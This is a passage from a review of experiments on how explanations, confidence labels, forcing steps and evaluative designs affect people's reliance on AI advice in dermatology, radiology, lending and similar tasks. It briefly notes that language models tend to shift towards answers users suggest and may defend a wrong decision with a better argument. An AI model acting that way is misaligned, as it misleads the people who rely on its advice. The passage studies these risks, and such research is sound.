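The displays that helped most when the advice was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written reasons produced the highest overall accuracy because the program was right five times out of six, although final accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. Compared with the bare diagnosis, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, and Xu and colleagues found the extra loss statistically significant (p = 0.035). If these effects held, written reasons would raise total accuracy for any program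 that was right more than 58% of the time (6.5/11.3), but they would not help people tell right advice from wrong.

In one case, the program mistook an irregular but noncancerous mole for a melanoma. The reason in GPT-4V's text was that the two halves of the mole did not match. This sounded sensible because participants had learned in a tutorial that asymmetry is a warning sign. When the advice was right, people also trusted written reasons more than heat maps or similar images that dermatologists had rated equally low in quality.

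This is partly due to the instructions given to GPT-4V, which were to give the reasons for the diagnosis, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else. These excluded evidence against the diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have made the text's tone more confident. The experiment therefore shows the danger of one-sided explanations, but a language model can also write other kinds.

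### Did physicians resist the wrong advice?

The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without advice, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and advice raised this by 21.5 points.

The physicians gained least from written reasons, 17.7 points compared with 25.8 from the diagnosis alone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

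Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

That may be true, but accuracy was a weak test of it here. The physicians were right only about one time in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the program's wrong diagnosis would be no less accurate. The lay people started at about 70% on a yes-or-no question, so their accuracy fell whenever wrong advice changed a correct answer.

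Xu and colleagues tried to account for the different tasks by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, more of whom deferred to the program. But they counted people as deferential if they got nothing right when the program was wrong. That measure would include a student who ignored the program but could not identify those diseases.

The results on confidence are more encouraging. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with written reasons than with the other displays, but written reasons made the match worse for lay people. A physician whose confidence follows accuracy knows better when to order a test or consult a dermatologist, even if the diagnosis does not improve.

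Among physicians who read written reasons, the share that Xu and colleagues classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came before the physician's own diagnosis.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without advice. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

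Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 points more often than those without advice and 7.2 points more often than those given short answers. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy over working without advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct, but how often the radiologists followed the advice only partly supports this conclusion.

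| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasons as with short answers, so the reasons helped them catch more errors only compared with the list. They did better with the reasons than with short answers because they followed right advice more often and because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons improved its diagnoses, so more of the advice was right.

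The researchers tried to separate these effects. Step-by-step reasons kept their advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for the correctness of the advice, but lost it when they included only patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Among these patients, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with short answers. But this second check excluded the patients for whom the format made the most difference to the advice.

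The result for the list is surprising because a list of alternatives should remind doctors that the first diagnosis may be wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The list was wrong about more patients, so the error rates in the table come from different sets of cases.

Spitzer and colleagues call the step-by-step format chain-of-thought, but the example they print gives the diagnosis first and then the reasons, so it looks more like an after-the-fact explanation than reasoning that led to an answer. It also lists "Pathological Confirmation" as a finding, although the case notes mention only that surgeons removed the patient's eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. A radiologist could catch this by comparing the text with the notes. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer such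 mistakes, but the experiment cannot show whether doctors would catch the ones that remain.

### Explanations, sources and arguments on both sides

Most people use language models without a specialist's knowledge of the subject. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this situation in 2025 with general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Readers can check a source outside the model's text, and they can take a contradiction as a warning without knowing the subject.

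Palod and colleagues chose problems whose answers would be hard for participants to check. They gave high school graduates questions from the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. There were five groups of 25 people.

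| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw reasoning text accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted more of both. Their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right therefore fits the one-sided argument better.

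Only the arguments for and against clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while also increasing acceptance of right ones. This is promising because a language model can easily write such arguments for any answer. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven points. A larger experiment is needed to settle whether arguments on both sides help.

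The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the system had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text. But the one-sided arguments had the weakest link to the system's calculation, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written them. DeepSeek-R1 had generated the reasoning text itself before answering.

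People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning text helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found the text unhelpful. Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning in this experiment, but users would lose that warning if developers trained models to write reasoning that always reads smoothly.

### Can users question the explanation?

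The main advantage of a language model over a printed explanation is that users can question it, and none of these experiments tested that. A loan officer could ask why the program ignored a recent pay rise, what would have changed the decision, or what the best argument against it is. MYCIN answered some questions like these, but only those its patterns and rules covered.

There is little direct evidence that such conversations improve decisions. The nearest comparison is *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, by Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), which concerns access to data, not explanations of advice. The researchers gave 134 industrial decision-makers three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. Some asked a language model about the data, and others read the data from a dashboard of charts and tables.

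People who used the language model found the work less demanding and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither group was consistently more accurate. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with charts and evidence that users can inspect. Less effort helps a busy manager, but the benefit would be doubtful if it came from checking less.

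The value of a follow-up answer depends on its source. MYCIN looked up its replies in a record of the consultation. When a loan officer asks a language model why it refused an applicant, the reply is usually more generated text, with no firmer link to the decision than the first explanation had. If the officer objects, the model may defend a wrong decision with a better argument, or it may accept a mistaken objection, since language models tend to shift towards answers that users suggest.

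Counterfactual replies are more useful, because the officer can test them. If the reply is that two more years in the same job would have changed the decision, the officer can enter the altered application to see whether the decision changes. The officer has to do this in a new conversation, because otherwise the model's prediction could influence its second decision.

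## What else helps people use advice selectively?

Besides adding explanations, designers can display the system's confidence, make people think before they accept its advice, or withhold the recommendation altogether. Most of these remedies are meant to reduce over-reliance, but a remedy can do that without improving anyone's judgement if it leads people to reject more correct advice along with the wrong advice.

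A simple way to check whether people have become more selective is to compare the share of right advice they accept with the share of wrong advice they accept. If the gap between the two widens, they have become more selective. If a new screen lowers both shares by 15 points, the gap stays the same, and people have only become more reluctant to accept advice.

### Showing how sure the system is

Many learned systems can give a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is right. The scores are well calibrated if the system is right on about 70% of the cases it scores at 70%, and likewise at other levels. Users could then accept advice with high scores and think harder about the rest.

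In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After predicting each of 40 cases, they chose between their own prediction and the system's. Some also read how many times out of ten the system was right about similar people.

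People who did not see the system's confidence score switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the score switched more often when it was above 80%. This was true even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing the system's answer.

Their final decisions were no more accurate, however, because their own answers were less accurate than the system's at every level of confidence. In a yes-or-no decision, the answer a calibrated system prefers has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a low confidence score alone is no reason to choose the other one. The user must also be more likely than the system to be right in such cases. Suppose the system is right 55% of the time in its least confident cases, the user is right 65% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the user is right in 0.65 × 0.45 = 29% of cases, and only the system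 is right in 0.55 × 0.35 = 19%, so the user should keep their own answer when the two disagree. If the user is right just 52% of the time, the figures are 23% and 26%, and the user should switch to the system's answer.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the confidence score with SHAP's bars. They reasoned that a prediction might look doubtful if no feature strongly supported it, but people again switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of the model's confidence. Only nine people saw the bars, which is too few to rule out a useful effect.

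In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effects of misleading confidence scores. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a simulated system's answer, labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The system was right on ten of the 20.

Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label matched its correctness (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), but by only 2 points when the label was reversed. People gave up right answers more readily when the system gave a wrong one with high confidence, and they tended to keep wrong answers when it gave the right one with low confidence.

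The suitable labels were never high for wrong advice, which no real score could match. Even a system with calibrated scores is wrong on one in five of the cases it scores at 80%. The 20-point difference therefore indicates how much a nearly perfect warning would help. The two sets of labels also came with different puzzles, which may account for part of the difference.

The experiment is better evidence of how readily people believe a label. Everyone saw a mix of labels, and only 8 of the 15 high or low ones suited the advice, little better than chance. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice, by 2.48 to 1.87 on a four-point scale. Whether the label suited the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

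Confidence scores can make people more selective, but only if the scores are accurate. They take almost no effort to read, so most of the work falls on the developer, who has to check them. Even that check can miss dangerous errors. The pneumonia system's scores could have been well calibrated on the hospital's records, and the system could still have endangered patients with asthma.

### Making people think before they accept

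A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea with people receiving advice from a program. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated program suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

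The researchers tested three forcing designs. People had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Others saw the suggestion and explanation at once, or worked without the program. The results for finding the main source of carbohydrates were:

| | No program | Suggestion at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
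| Right when the program was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the program when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance by 16 points but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the program was right about three-quarters of the meals, the totals imply that people accepted about 72% of its right advice without forced reflection and 67% with it. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice therefore grew from about 8 points to 19. These rough figures suggest that people became more selective as well as more reluctant to accept advice. Even so, people without the program did much better on the meals it got wrong.

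One drawback was that people found the program more complex when the design forced them to reflect. Across all the designs, people who were better at resisting wrong advice also tended to like and trust the program less.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forced reflection helped only the half who enjoyed effort more. When the program was wrong, their share of right answers rose from 2% to 11%. The other half's share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. On the easier part, finding the source of the carbohydrates, both halves gained by similar amounts. The people who enjoyed effort more were also the ones who liked the program less when it forced them to reflect.

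How people use advice also depends on what they are asked to think about before they review it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used a language model for writing tasks. The model first listed the steps it would take. Before reviewing the model's draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to participants' mental load, but participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse.

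### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making people commit to an answer first is the simplest way to force reflection, and several experiments support it. People who estimated apartment prices before they saw the pricing model corrected its mistakes better, and fewer physicians deferred to the skin disease program when they made their own diagnosis first. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites two more experiments. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people performed better with a system's help if they had decided first. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who had decided first agreed with the system less often, although that alone doesn't show that they used its advice more selectively.

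Spillner and colleagues got the opposite result. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated system was right about 11 of them. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the other half decided first and could change their minds after seeing it.

Deciding before they saw the advice made people, if anything, less selective. They accepted wrong advice significantly more often, whether or not the system gave explanations, but accepted only slightly more advice overall (p = 0.06). Since most of the advice was right, their acceptance of right advice cannot have risen nearly as much as their acceptance of wrong advice.

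Participants' stated trust was only weakly correlated with how often they agreed with the system (0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about universities reported more trust but did not rely on the system more. Explanations were associated with higher reported trust among people who decided first and lower trust among those who did not, but they had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong advice.

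The errors may have been easier to notice in Buçinca's experiment than in Spillner's. Buçinca's program overlooked an ingredient that anyone could see in the photograph, so a person who had already noticed the rice had a clear reason to doubt a suggestion that ignored it. Spillner's team chose at random which predictions would be wrong, so a participant who had made a hesitant guess from a table of grades had little basis for rejecting the advice.

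The evidence that deciding first helps is also less direct than it looks. Buçinca and colleagues combined three designs in their main comparison, and only one of them made people decide first. Green and Chen measured performance, which can improve just because people accept more of the advice. Motivation may matter too. Spillner's participants earned the same fee however they answered, while Buçinca's top performers won a small bonus.

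### Evidence for several answers instead of one recommendation

Someone who decides before seeing the advice still gets one recommendation and the reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. He compares today's systems to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you which decision is right and then defends it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls systems like Prudence "evaluative AI".

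His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's color, scarring and occasional bleeding count for it, while the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of color count against it. The doctor can then check the other diagnoses in the same way.

Miller bases the proposal on research showing that experts tend to think of a likely answer quickly and then test it. In a 2003 study of anesthesiology residents, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best residents formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. An explanation that only defends a recommendation gives a doctor little help in finding such evidence.

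Miller recommends the approach for decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He concedes that it will probably take more mental effort and that users may ignore the evidence, as they have ignored explanations. When he described the two friends during a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence. But *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that busy professionals may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

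*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the proposal with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The system, a naive Bayes classifier, calculated each feature's weight of evidence for or against a price. It was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw its recommendation and the evidence behind it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices without a recommendation.

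| What people saw | Agreed with the system when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8 points |
| Only the evidence for the hidden recommendation | 58.8% | 54.2% | 5 points |
| Evidence for all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22 points |

Showing people the evidence for every price, without a recommendation, made them more selective and took no longer. One reason may be that they could see when two prices had similar support, which was a sign that the system was unsure. The other design without a recommendation did equally well on over-reliance, but it only made people agree with the system less, whether it was right or wrong.

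This evidence still comes from the system, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as a recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence favored a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this evidence while explaining their reasoning chose medium.

A later experiment did not find the same benefit. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes. If H is the share of present themes that a person correctly reports and F is the share of absent themes that the person wrongly reports, then:

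sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 0.84. Someone with H = 0.8 and F = 0.2 has a sensitivity of 1.7 and a threshold of 0. Someone with H = 0.9 and F = 0.34 has the same sensitivity but a threshold of −0.43. The second person finds more of the themes only because they say yes more readily, which also leads to more false alarms.

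Some participants had no help. Others received a recommendation from a simulated system that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group had only the tools. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so withholding the recommendation did not measurably improve people's judgment.

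The threshold did change. Compared with people who had no help, it was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower with a recommendation and the tools, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. With the tools alone it was 0.09 lower, which could be chance. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations make people settle for less evidence, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.19 is small given the uncertainty in both figures. A lower threshold was also not necessarily worse, because people without help had a very high one, 1.16, and so were strongly inclined to say no. It would be worse in Benk and Miller's example of a forensic analyst, where a false yes could put an innocent person under suspicion.

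Evaluative AI was also slow in this experiment. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with the tools alone and 28.9 with a bare recommendation.

### Teaching users where a system fails

If people knew which cases the system tends to get wrong, they could reject its wrong advice without any change to the screen, but practice does not reliably teach them this. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants saw the right answer after each of 20 practice cases and 40 real ones. Those who saw no confidence scores still relied on the system about equally in its strong and weak areas.

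Telling users where a system performs well or poorly is more promising. In the experiments on descriptions of AI behavior, people could make better decisions once they knew how a system performed on particular groups of cases. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest telling users where a system has low confidence.

Lessons help people use advice selectively only if they cover which advice is likely to be wrong. Learning why the camouflage aid made mistakes, or how the writing assistant worked, did not help people reject wrong advice.

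Timing may matter as well. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which interventions at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than courses about errors in thinking. Those courses dealt with doctors' own mistakes rather than a program's, so the comparison is indirect. Still, a loan officer who sees a warning beside an application does not have to remember last year's training. Before adding such warnings, the developer has to find the groups on which the system fails, and must repeat this after each update.

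### Comparing and combining designs

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs on one task, planning meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone and then with advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they gave it up in 94 of 203 cases (46%). So wrong advice swayed people about as often as right advice did.

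Of the six designs, showing confidence levels produced one of the clearest gains in accuracy (p = 0.004). Neither reflective questions from the system nor asking people to state their own confidence produced a significant gain. But this ranking may partly reflect how often people accepted the advice, rather than how selectively they used it, since the system was right 78% of the time and people alone 65%. Only 18 people used each design.

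Combining remedies does not necessarily help. Asking both questions about writing plans may have worked less well than asking only the one about assumptions. Tools for exploring other interpretations did not restore people's threshold while a recommendation was on the screen.

A combination that takes less effort is to use one remedy to decide when to apply another. Buçinca's and Spillner's teams suggest interrupting people only in selected cases, such as when the system is unsure. Suppose a lending program makes 12 mistakes in 100 applications, and 8 of them are among the 20 applications with the lowest confidence scores. Making the officer decide first on those 20 would give a chance to catch two-thirds of the mistakes with a fifth of the effort. The officer would get no warning about the other four mistakes, because their confidence scores were higher.
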